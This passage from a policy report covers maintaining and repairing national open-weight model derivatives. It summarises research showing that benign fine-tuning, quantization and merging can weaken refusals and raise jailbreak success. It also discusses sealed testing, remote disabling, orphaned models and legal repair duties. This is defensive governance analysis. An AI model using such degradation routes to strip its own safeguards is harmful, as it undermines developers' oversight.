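A derivative that passes the test may stay in service for years while its holder keeps changing it. More fine-tuning is the obvious danger, since a Llama model lost much of its refusal behavior after training on school mathematics. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks on speech models from single digits to as much as 87%. The highest rate came from recordings that the researchers had filtered by how close they were to harmful ones. *SPQR* (2025) reports that safety-trained image generators can produce unsafe pictures again after ordinary training.

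Holders also compress models to run them more cheaply. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. In the toy model with two weights, this can undo a patch. Derivative A with the patch at strength 0.5 has weights (0.30, −0.25), and it refuses the harmful request with a score of 0.05. Rounding each weight to the nearest 0.25 gives (0.25, −0.25), which lowers the score to zero, so the model complies. At strength 0.8, the model still refuses after the same rounding.

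Real models seem to behave similarly. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 4-bit compression broke the model's weakest refusals. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), a small Qwen model refused to write a phishing message at full precision but wrote it after compression. Pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, could make refusals fail altogether. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites studies in which compression left refusals intact or strengthened them, so the direction of the change is hard to predict.

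Ordinary quality scores don't reliably show whether compression has made a model less safe. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that compressing only a model's working memory during a conversation could abruptly weaken its safety, and that a standard measure of text quality didn't detect this. Compression can also bring back private data. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites research in which compressed models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget. If the defect was a memorised hospital record, the holder has to test whether the compressed model still reveals it.

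Merging dilutes a patch by simple arithmetic. If a holder averages its patched derivative D₁ + p with another institution's unpatched derivative D₂, the result is

½(D₁ + p) + ½D₂ = ½(D₁ + D₂) + ½p

Merging a patched derivative evenly with an unpatched copy halves the patch's strength. Derivative A in the toy model needs a strength of at least 0.43, so a patch at 0.8 would fall to 0.4 and stop working. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a related effect in real models. Mixing tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen back towards their bases lowered their scores on a toxicity test, while their hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may show unsafe behaviour that neither parent had. Merging can also make a model safer, as *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) notes, but a holder would have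 to test the merged model to know whether it had.

A pass should count only for the weights file and serving set-up that were tested, and the holder should retest when either changes. After fine-tuning, merging or pruning, the holder should run the whole acceptance test. After compression or a change in the serving software, the holder can begin with the safety prompts and the look-alikes, run in the exact format that the public will use.

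New attacks are a reason to retest a model even if it hasn't changed. When *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) replaced a set of 2024 safety prompts with more realistic ones, the English safety score of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, fell from 0.81 to 0.62 on a scale where 1 is safest.

### Who runs the test

The holder can test fastest and has everything it needs, including the weights and people who speak the language. But it also wants the derivative to pass, and if the weights are secret, nobody else can tell whether the file it tested is the one in service.

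| Tester | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | How the exact weights behave without a filter | That its report is complete and honest |
| Core team, through the public service | Whether users can still trigger the defect | Whether the weights are repaired or a filter is hiding the defect |
| National AI safety institute with access to the weights | How the weights behave under local law and in local usage | To other countries, that it is independent of its own government |
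| Outside tester under seal | How the exact weights behave on prompts the holder has never seen | That the service uses those weights, unless it checks separately |

Filters already affect published safety scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores on AIR-BENCH Live because their providers' filters blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

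The Forum also regards national AI safety institutes as natural partners for this work because they can bring native speakers and technical experts together on secure computers. But their independence varies, and an institute that only marks answers collected by someone else can't vouch for a repair. In the exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, Singapore's institute ran the tests for all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them for Japanese and Mandarin. Kenya's institute annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), there is no record that Kenya's institute had direct access to the models, chose the measures or had a right to repeat the test.

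Sealed testing could give an outsider stronger evidence without revealing the weights. The holder would load the repaired model onto a computer with no network connection and record the file's hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. The tester would bring the hidden prompts and a scoring program. Only the hash and the failure counts would leave the room, and both sides would watch the machine being wiped. To check that the public service runs the same weights, the tester could ask the sealed model and the service the same few hundred ordinary questions with random sampling switched off. If the weights are the same, nearly all the answers should match.

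Such a test would cost more and take longer to arrange than the holder's own, so for a dangerous defect, the holder should test and deploy the repair first, then confirm it with the sealed test within a few weeks. The outsider's access would still be limited, and a tester who can't inspect the weights or the training data can search for a hidden trigger only by guessing at prompts.

The Forum warns that if the defect concerns chemical weapons or cyberattacks, export controls may restrict who can handle the hidden prompts in another country. The core team might then have to describe the defect in general terms and let each country's institute write its own variants. The results would be harder to compare across 20 derivatives, but the prompts would come from people who know how a local attacker would phrase the request.

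## Derivatives that nobody maintains

A derivative needs a holder who can patch and test it. Some national derivatives will no longer have one while people are still using them. In the Android data, the kernel branches that had not received a fix accounted for most of the exposure, and unmaintained derivatives could account for most of it in a consortium.

### How a derivative loses its holder

The most obvious reason a derivative loses its maintainers is that funding runs out. For example, a government might fund a national model for three years. When the grant ends, the laboratory moves its engineers to other work, but two ministries keep using the model. Derivatives can also lose their maintainers for other reasons, and what remains afterward depends on the reason.

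| What happened | What usually remains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The programme lost its funding | Weights, and perhaps archived data | People and computing power |
| The few people who understood the model left | Weights, data and the institution | Knowledge of how they tuned and tested it |
| The holder lost the training data or recipe | Weights and staff | Any way to repeat the national training |
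| The member left the consortium | Everything needed for local maintenance | Warnings, fixes and new bases |
| A third party copied and retuned the weights | A file of weights | A maintainer and any link to the core team |

Small teams are a particular worry. *MALTA* (2026) cites studies in which software projects that depended on very few people were more likely to be abandoned. Once the developers are gone, outsiders often can't repeat the training because the developers never disclosed their data. *When Models Meet Users* cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, of which only 14% disclosed their training datasets.

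An active team may also stop maintaining an old model when it moves to a new one. Singapore's SEA-LION team has since switched from Llama 3 to another base, so a fix for Llama would help only a version the team may no longer want to work on. Users of the old version may not notice the new one. Developers on Hugging Face often create a separate page for each release, according to *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024).

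It is also not always clear that a holder has stopped maintaining its derivative. The essay *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes burnt-out maintainers who still merge typo fixes but leave anything difficult open for years. A holder in that state might acknowledge a warning promptly but never train or test the repair.

### Orphan vulnerabilities in copied code

An orphan vulnerability is a known flaw that survives in copied code after the original project has fixed it. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022), in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, traced four such flaws through World of Code, a research archive of nearly all public code. For each flaw, their tool collected the versions of the affected file from before and after the fix. It then found every project that had ever contained one of the old versions and checked which version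 the project had in 2021. The results for three of the flaws follow.

| Flaw | Fixed in the original | Copies still vulnerable | Copies fixed | Copies changed in some other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpng, an image library | 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |
| Heartbleed, in the encryption library OpenSSL | 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |
| A later flaw in OpenSSL | March 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |

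Heartbleed let attackers read secrets from a server's memory and made headlines around the world. That publicity, and seven years to act, probably explain why so few vulnerable copies were left. The libpng flaw had been public for more than three years, but hardly anyone had applied the fix.

The large counts overstate the danger, because many of the copies are forks that nobody has touched for years. The 1,614 copies of the later OpenSSL flaw came from only 132 independent projects, and about half of those hadn't changed in the previous 18 months. But four of the 132 were popular, with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub.

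Reid and colleagues then picked 82 independent, recently active projects with the libpng flaw and sent each one a finished patch. Within two weeks, seven maintainers had accepted it and one had moved to a newer libpng. Two said they would keep the vulnerable code. The other 72 didn't answer. Two weeks is a short wait, though the maintainers only had to review the patch.

*Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain* (Reid, Rahkema and Walden, 2023), a follow-up covering many more flaws, had much the same results. It found about three million copies of vulnerable files in 719,131 projects. Of these copies, 94.4% had never changed and 3.3% had received the original project's fix. The researchers also wrote to popular projects that published a security contact. Two-thirds replied, and half had removed the flaw a month later. These projects were probably better run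 to begin with, but the difference from the 82 is large enough to suggest that a working security contact helps.

Automatic warnings can miss undeclared copies. GitHub's Dependabot, which alerts developers to vulnerable dependencies, flagged none of the libpng copies because it reads a project's list of declared dependencies, and these weren't listed. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a study that found 207 npm packages with flaws that npm's own audit missed for the same reason. A search of the register would likewise miss a retuned model with no declared parent.

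### Abandoned packages

Even widely used software loses its maintainers fairly often. Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues followed 28,100 popular npm packages from 2015 to 2020 and found that maintainers abandoned 4,108 of them, or 15% (*Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, 2025). *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) cites a study of 1,127 projects in which more than half were inactive within four years.

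National programmes have budgets and staff, so they may abandon derivatives at a lower rate, though an election can end several projects at once. If each of 20 derivatives independently had a 15% chance of losing its maintainers within six years, the consortium should expect three to lose them. The chance that all 20 would keep their maintainers would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%.

Users are slow to remove abandoned packages. Of 2,288 active projects that depended directly on one, only 18% ever removed it, after 13.5 months on average. Miller and colleagues estimate that, at any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package if its maintainers had announced that they were stopping. A departing team can write such a notice in an hour, which makes it one of the easiest measures available.

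### Neglected models on hubs and servers

The evidence on models mostly concerns unsafe files and outdated server software. Both show how people treat a model after installing it, though neither is the same as dangerous behaviour by the model.

Hugging Face displays security warnings from outside scanners. Nguyen and colleagues found that 3,757 of the 16,977 flagged models still appeared in public code, in 5,040 projects. At least 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face also referred to a flagged model. Some of this use is harmless, since the most frequently used flagged model exists only for software tests. But 449 projects used one flagged text classifier, and only four of its 24 derivatives had moved to a safer file format.

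In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. They found 152,137 addresses in all. Across five known flaws in Ollama, the share of outdated servers that later installed a fixed version at the same address ranged from 0.43% to 2.90%. Average security across all servers improved mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones started with newer software.

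The study tracked addresses rather than servers, so it would miss an owner who upgraded while moving to another address. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. Still, the researchers saw very few owners upgrade Ollama, which is far easier than patching and retesting a derivative.

### What others can do without the holder

Anyone with a derivative's weights can add a patch to them, as Han and Takahashi did in an experiment with strangers' models from Hugging Face. A ministry doing this in practice would have to run the acceptance tests itself or pay somebody to do it, and it would also have to learn that the patch exists. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that there is no established channel for sending patches to deployed models, and that people who run a model offline may never hear of an update. People who use the model through somebody else's service can't patch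 it.

A company that runs the derivative for its customers can put a filter in front of it. Companies that only rent out computers usually can't, because they don't see the requests, but they can warn their customers. In the Ollama study, the five networks with the most exposed servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies, so Xu and colleagues suggest that such companies notify their tenants. Neither measure covers a derivative that an organization, such as a ministry, runs on a server in its own building.

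Model hubs can attach a warning to the derivative's page or remove the page. Warnings mainly reach people who are about to download the model. On npm, for instance, a deprecation message appears when somebody newly installs the package (*An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem*, 2024). Removal is stronger, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. It doesn't stop determined ones. After Runway took the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face in 2024, other users re-uploaded copies there. Removing the page also removes the most obvious place to post a warning and a fix, so a hub should probably start with the warning if the derivative is in public service.

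A custodian is an institution that takes over maintenance. Red Hat did this for PHP 5.3 after the original developers stopped, at least for its own customers. Volunteers have formed organisations that look after abandoned packages, an approach that *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) recommends as a general solution. The Python and npm package sites have procedures for taking over a project's name, but *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* says that these routinely take longer than making a fork under a new name.

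If a model's holder deposits the weights, data, training recipe and test prompts with a custodian in advance, the custodian could repeat the national training. A custodian with only the weights is limited to patching and filtering. The deposit should also include the test programs, since nobody may be maintaining those either. Of 28 open-source tools for testing the robustness of machine-learning models, 22 were inactive, according to *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026).

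The custodian also needs funding, and a government may refuse to give its model to a foreign body. Tapestry has at least one possible custodian. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, Ayah Bdeir used the Paris workshop to offer her organisation, Current AI, as a potential partner for work that no single member naturally owns, including maintenance and funding.

Ending the licence achieves less. Meta can terminate its Llama licences if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model, but running a defective old version isn't in itself a breach. An institution with lawyers would probably obey a termination notice, but an anonymous user could ignore it. Only 32% of the 159,000 models on Hugging Face specified a licence, so many have no clear terms to enforce. If Tapestry's partners own their derivatives outright, the core team may have no licence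 to terminate.

### An end-of-life date

A holder can tell users at the start when maintenance will end. Commercial models provide some evidence on how much notice people need, because their makers switch old versions off. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined public code whose developers had moved from a retired model or service to a replacement. An estimated 82% of these moves came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, with a year's notice.

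The one-year figure comes from a single service. Its users had to rewrite their code, so they may have planned further ahead. The sample also leaves out every application whose developers never moved. But the general pattern is plausible, and it held when Kim compared retirements with different notice periods.

A vague end-of-life date seems to work badly. Google first gave an "earliest" shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, then postponed the shutdown by two months. Developers moved off the model at a nearly constant rate for months, with no rush before either date. The problem is worse for a derivative, because the model keeps working after its end-of-life date and users can put off the move indefinitely.

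*Silent Updates* (2026) has a checklist for commercial providers that would suit a derivative's first release. It covers whether there is a written policy, how much notice users get, how long support lasts and whether the old and new versions overlap. A national holder should add who will receive the data and weights. Such a policy helps when a programme ends on schedule. If the team loses its funding two years early, users have only what it deposited by then, and third parties who copied the weights may never have seen the date support was due to end.

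### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A copy of the weights runs without contacting the institution it came from, so deleting the original doesn't affect existing copies. The core team can ask registered users to delete their copies, but it can't verify that they did or find copies it doesn't know about. Compressing or retuning a copy changes the file, so a hub that searches for exact duplicates would miss it.

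In 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the first LLaMA model on application. Within about a week, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta could not retrieve them through takedown requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which says there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

A company that keeps its weights private can switch off a defective model for everybody on the same day, but shutdowns also have drawbacks for users. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counted 1,348 research papers whose experiments nobody can repeat through an official service, because the makers had shut down every major closed model the researchers had used.

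### Expiry and remote disabling

If a consortium built a similar switch into its derivatives, operators could bypass it. An expiry date written into a weights file works only if the program that loads the file checks the date, and anyone can use a different program. Encryption is somewhat stronger. The core team could encrypt the weights and issue a new key every few months, but the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an operator could save the decrypted copy.

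Preventing that requires special hardware that never releases the decrypted weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research on locking models into hardware. But whoever controls the decryption keys then controls the model, and a holder that can't access its own weights can't freely retune them or move them to another maker's chips.

Tapestry's members joined on the promise that nobody could take their models away. An off switch would break that promise even if the core team meant to use it only for safety, and a court order, sanctions or a stolen key could turn off a country's health service assistant.

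A remote switch would be poorly targeted, even though a disbanded team isn't exercising any control and its users are left with the danger. People who wanted the defect would keep an unlocked copy. The switch would work best against institutions that kept the required software, which are also the most likely to respond if someone called them.

A shutoff switch that the country itself controls avoids most of the objection. A ministry could set its server to stop the assistant unless a named official confirms every three months that somebody maintains the model. Nobody abroad could trigger the switch, but it would protect only that service, and a missed confirmation could shut the service down at a bad moment. In May 2019 a certificate that Mozilla had let expire disabled most Firefox add-ons around the world. An orphaned derivative is especially likely to miss such a deadline, so the service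 needs a fallback, such as a telephone line or a search page. Local expiry is worth having with that fallback, but expiry controlled by the core team is not, at least for members who joined on the promise of ownership.

### A ministry's assistant

In a hypothetical case, a labour ministry runs an assistant that answers questions about benefits. The assistant uses a derivative from a national laboratory whose team disbanded 14 months ago. The core team discovers that a certain wording makes the base model explain how to forge identity documents, and sends out a warning with a patch and a filter.

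On day 0 the message to the laboratory bounces. The register lists the ministry as a place of deployment, so the core team telephones the ministry and, on day 3, reaches an official who can act. The ministry runs the 50 test prompts, and 14 of them work. It installs the filter on day 4.

The filter stops nine attacks in ten. If ten a day would otherwise succeed, one a day still will, or about 120 in four months. So the ministry also restricts the assistant to a list of benefit topics and sends all other questions to its telephone line.

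A contractor tries the patch on a copy of the model. At half strength, 11 of 300 hidden test prompts still work. At full strength none do, but the model refuses 7% more of the harmless questions, including many from people who have lost their papers and ask how to prove their identity. The ministry had set a limit of two points on that increase, so it rejects the patch on day 15. The model can't be retrained because the laboratory's archive contains the weights but not the data.

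The ministry now has to decide how urgently to replace the model. *Designing Abandabot* reports interviews with 22 open-source maintainers about when an abandoned dependency matters. They said it depended on how deeply the project relied on it, whether there were alternatives, how important its function was and what outside pressures applied. The ministry's assistant is connected to the claims system, thousands of people use it, and the law requires the ministry to answer in two languages. But the ministry does have an alternative in the newest corrected base, which handles both languages about as well as the old derivative did.

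On day 20 the ministry chooses that base and decides to supply the benefit rules with each question instead of tuning the model. Kim found that developers who replaced a retired model changed a median of 14 files and added 693 lines if their application used fine-tuning, compared with two files and six lines if it used only prompts. The fine-tuning figure comes from just 62 cases, but the comparison suggests that the ministry's next replacement will be much easier.

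The ministry spends most of the next three months testing. It puts 5,000 old questions to both models, and officials read every answer that changed. They find 90 answers that were right before and are now wrong, nearly all about one disability allowance, and correct the text that the new model receives. From day 110, a tenth of users get the new assistant. On day 130, the ministry switches off the old one and deletes its weights, including the backups.

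Two town councils have copied the old assistant. One moves to the new service. The other's copy runs on a contractor's server, and nobody answers the ministry's letters. The register can mark the ministry's own deployment as retired, but it must keep listing the second council's copy as affected.

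## What derivative holders should be obliged to do

The labour ministry in this example fixed its assistant because one official answered the phone and took the warning seriously. Few of the laws and licences in force in December 2026 would clearly have required the ministry to act.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

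The amended AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers in any country that place a model on the EU market. A model that its developer uses only internally can also count as placed on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. An Indian laboratory that serves only people in India would have no obligations under the Act.

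The provider of a consortium's model is typically the coordinator, though it can be the consortium itself, according to the law firm Freshfields. A frontier-scale base would also bring stricter duties, because the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The provider of such a model must test it against attacks, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act exempts open-source models from some of the ordinary duties unless they pose systemic risk.

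A holder that tunes the base becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission assumes a significant change when the tuning takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. According to Freshfields, a holder that can't find out or estimate the original computation should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

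National tuning rarely comes close. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × weights × tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Nanda's developers added 65 billion tokens of Hindi to a model they had enlarged to 87 billion weights:

Llama 3.1 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Nanda's Hindi training: 6 × 87 billion × 65 billion ≈ 3.4 × 10²² FLOP

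That is about 0.5% of the original, even though Nanda is one of the more heavily tuned national models. Its developers would have needed about 60 times as much text to cross the threshold. Even then, the Commission would expect them to document only their own changes and the new training data. These guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Tapestry's members don't fit this scheme well. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, later work by the original provider, or on its behalf, always counts as the same model, and the one-third test applies only to downstream developers. A Tapestry member would be both an original provider and a downstream developer, since it helps train the base and then tunes its own copy. If the consortium were the provider, a regulator could conceivably treat a member's derivative as another version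 of the consortium's model. The founding agreement should therefore state that members tune their copies on their own behalf, not the consortium's.

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a government couldn't remove a tax office's assistant from the Act's scope by letting the army use the same derivative.

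The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act from 27 July 2026. An independent guide with the same title finds that the Omnibus rolled back no rules already in force, including the duties for general-purpose models. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and those for sensitive uses, such as deciding who receives welfare benefits, now start in December 2027. The Omnibus also confirms that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities still supervise most systems that one organisation builds on another's model. If a jointly trained base model had a defect, the Commission would therefore deal with the core team, and each national authority would deal with the services in its country.

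The amended Act comes closest to a duty to repair in its new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to recital 12 of the Omnibus, providers should correct misuse that they observe or that others report, including ways around their safeguards. The measures have to be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for instance as open source. A holder couldn't safely ignore a warning that its image generator produces such material. No comparable rule covers a lightly tuned chatbot that explains how to forge documents, unless somebody builds it into a high-risk system.

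### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for software and hardware that connect to a device or network. The duties it places on manufacturers resemble those a consortium would want to place on derivative holders. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever maintains the component, repair its own product and share any fix it has developed. This article, like most of the Act, applies from 11 December 2027.

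Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack, which the Commission interprets as when an initial assessment has established the attack with reasonable certainty. But the EU's reporting platform doesn't yet record when manufacturers become aware of exploited vulnerabilities, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A consortium can avoid disputes over when a derivative holder became aware by counting from the delivery of a written warning.

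The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source software over the long term without being its manufacturer. From December 2027, a steward will need to have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development, but it won't have to fix any vulnerabilities. The AI Alliance could qualify as a steward if the base counted as open-source software. But Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission requires the source code to be public, so a base that only members could download wouldn't count.

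Whether the Act covers weights is uncertain. It defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". A weights file contains numbers and no instructions, so on a narrow reading it is data. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software* reads the definition broadly to include any code that lets people give a computer orders, but even this reading requires code.

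The better argument for coverage is that people rarely use weights alone. A phone app with a built-in derivative is clearly software, and the derivative's weights determine much of what the app does, so a weakness in the weights is a weakness in the product. CMS's *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included* similarly argues that a business building AI into its product faces much the same legal consequences whether it uses a commercial service or an open model.

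On this view the Act covers the app, but it is doubtful whether it covers a weights file alone. The Act usually doesn't cover a chatbot that runs on a ministry's own servers, because users never receive the software. This is a large gap, since many people would use a national model that way. The Omnibus did not change how the Act interacts with the AI Act, and the Commission has indicated that it may publish guidance on this.

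The defect also has to be one that a cyber threat can exploit. A backdoor that sends out private credentials clearly qualifies. A jailbreak is debatable, and a wrong date for National Day doesn't qualify. Products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence are exempt here too.

Tuning a model can more easily make a holder responsible for it under this Act than under the AI Act. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer, however little computation the change took. The new manufacturer is responsible for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects the product's overall security. A holder who retrained all the weights could hardly argue that it had changed only one part.

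### A Chinese rule and the open-weight licences

China's interim measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop producing it, correct the problem with measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. A draft from April 2023 gave providers three months to retrain the model, but the final text sets no fixed deadline.

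In mainland China, the duty to repair a dangerous defect falls on whoever offers the service to the public, even if somebody else trained the base model, so a holder there couldn't leave the repair to the core team. But the same article also requires providers to suppress political speech, including calls to overthrow the socialist system. A consortium's rules about "unsafe" answers could also end up requiring this kind of suppression.

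Licences for open weights seldom require updates. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for many Qwen models, lets people run any version for as long as they like. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence doesn't require updates either, but it does require anyone who distributes a derivative to put "Llama" at the start of its name, which at least shows where it came from. Meta also asks people, in its use policy, to report bugs that could lead to misuse.

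OpenRAIL-M, the licence of the early Stable Diffusion models, requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model" and allows the licensor to restrict use remotely if users break the terms. Google's terms for Gemma 2, the base of Singapore's third SEA-LION model, reserve a similar right to restrict use.

The OpenRAIL-M wording would work badly for a consortium because it sets no deadline and doesn't distinguish a safety fix from a new version with different abilities. A holder would have to accept both to comply.

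### Should a safety fix be binding?

One position is that everyone who uses the base should have to install its safety fixes. The best argument for it is that some defects endanger people far from the derivative. If a base model gives useful help with a biological weapon, an attacker needs only one public service that still has the defect, so repairing 19 of the 20 services protects almost nobody. A country that leaves such a defect unfixed imposes a risk on people who had no say in the decision.

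The experiments are a reason not to require a particular patch, though. Han and Takahashi's patch left three of eight small Llama derivatives worse overall, and the Chinese model that became safe with a full-strength patch mostly stopped answering in Chinese. If every holder had to install the same fix, any mistake the core team made in it would also reach every country at once.

Tapestry's anti-capture principle is also a political reason not to give a core team the right to change national models. The AI Alliance promises on its launch page that the protocol itself will enforce national, cultural and industrial sovereignty. A core team with that right would have the kind of power that members joined to escape, and a later core team might use it for other purposes.

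But the principle is narrower than it appears. The AI Alliance reports that Nguyễn objected in Paris to losing things "because somebody changed their business model or their strategy". A duty that every member accepted before receiving the base is not a change of strategy, and having to answer a warning takes nothing away from anyone. The principle counts against fixes that the core team imposes alone or that contain other changes, but it doesn't establish a right to run a service that endangers people elsewhere.

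Only an agreement can settle this conflict, though Nguyễn would prefer not to rely on agreements. The architecture gives other countries no technical way to make a holder repair its derivative.

A middle position is to require a result and let holders choose the method. Holders would have to reduce the defect to an agreed rate or lower by an agreed date, whether by patching, rebasing, retraining or switching the service off. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities without delay and names updates as one way to do so.

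This seems the best of the three, because a holder can reject a bad patch but must still fix the defect. It also gives the core team a reason to make patches that holders want. Its weakness is that whoever writes the test gains much of the power that used to come from dictating the method. If the test counts an answer about contraception as a failure, the holder has to suppress that answer somehow.

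### Universal rules and national choices

The charter of Tapestry's alignment group, published by the AI Alliance, leaves open "which parts of safety are universal base constraints versus sovereign alignment choices". A workable test is who gets hurt if one country refuses to fix the defect. A rule should be universal only if the harm readily crosses borders or falls on other members, and no member's law protects the behaviour.

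Practical help with weapons of mass destruction meets this test, as do attacks on computer systems, planted backdoors, leaks of another member's private data and child sexual abuse material. Criticism of a religion, advice on abortion, jokes about a head of state and disputed facts don't. Taiwan's developers, for example, wanted to correct the date of National Day, but if the core team started settling questions about borders or history for 20 governments, some of them would soon leave the project.

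Even a rule that almost everybody accepts can differ between countries. The EU's ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and its recitals list the body parts that count as intimate. Another country might choose a different scope and a different list. The recitals also confirm that testers may generate abuse material to check that a system complies, where national law permits it. In a country that does not permit it, a holder's staff could commit a crime by running the acceptance test, so an authorised body elsewhere would have to run it for them.

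Forged identity documents are a harder case. Fake passports are made for crossing borders, so instructions for making them could reasonably be on the universal list. But the patch the ministry tried also blocked people who had lost their papers and wanted to know how to prove their identity. The universal rule should cover forging instructions, and each holder should write the similar but harmless requests used to test that a fix doesn't block too much. This lets countries influence the test without weakening the rule.

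Universal rules have to apply to each finished derivative as well as to the shared base, because ordinary national tuning can wear down the refusals a derivative inherits. The AI Alliance promises that one member's choices about values will never leak into the base, which protects the other members, but no similar protection keeps the base's refusals intact in a derivative.

The members should agree on the list before they receive the base. A later addition could require approval from two-thirds of them and apply only to derivatives of bases released after the vote. A member that disagreed could stay on its old base under the old rules. The drawback is that existing holders would have no obligation to act on a danger nobody had foreseen, so the core team would have to persuade them.

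### What each duty would achieve

States often cannot be sued in one another's courts, and few would let a foreign court order changes to a public service. Members can therefore enforce a duty only if they can detect a breach and have something to withhold from the member responsible.

| Duty | Failure it prevents | Cost to the holder | Enforceability against a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the derivative and name a contact | Warnings reach nobody | A few hours a year | High, since the core team can refuse the base until the holder registers |
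| Keep the data and recipe | Nobody can repeat the national training | Storage, and sometimes a conflict with privacy law | Low, since a loss may show only when somebody needs them |
| Answer warnings | The core team can't tell delay from refusal | Somebody on call | High, since silence is obvious |
| Fix or mitigate by a deadline | The defect stays in use | Days to months of work | Medium, since outsiders can test only public services |
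| Publish test results | Holders claim repairs that don't work | Native speakers' time, and some embarrassment | Medium, since a missing result is easier to spot than a false one |
| Report defects upstream | Other holders remain exposed to a defect that one has found | A report, and the fix if there is one | Low, since nobody sees what a holder keeps quiet |
| Respect embargoes | Attackers learn of the defect first | About two weeks of silence | Low, since leaks are hard to trace |
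| Announce end of life | People go on using an orphaned derivative | A notice and a deposit with a custodian | Low once the team has gone |

The duties to register and to answer warnings are the easiest to justify. They take little effort, other members can see whether a holder complies, and most of the other duties depend on them. A consortium should adopt these two even if it can agree on nothing else.

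Keeping the data takes little storage. At six bytes per token, Nanda's 65 billion Hindi tokens would take up about 390 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. The main obstacle is legal, because the holder may have a duty to delete some data after a few years. In that case the holder could keep the recipe and a list of the data's sources, and say in the register that it can no longer repeat the training exactly.

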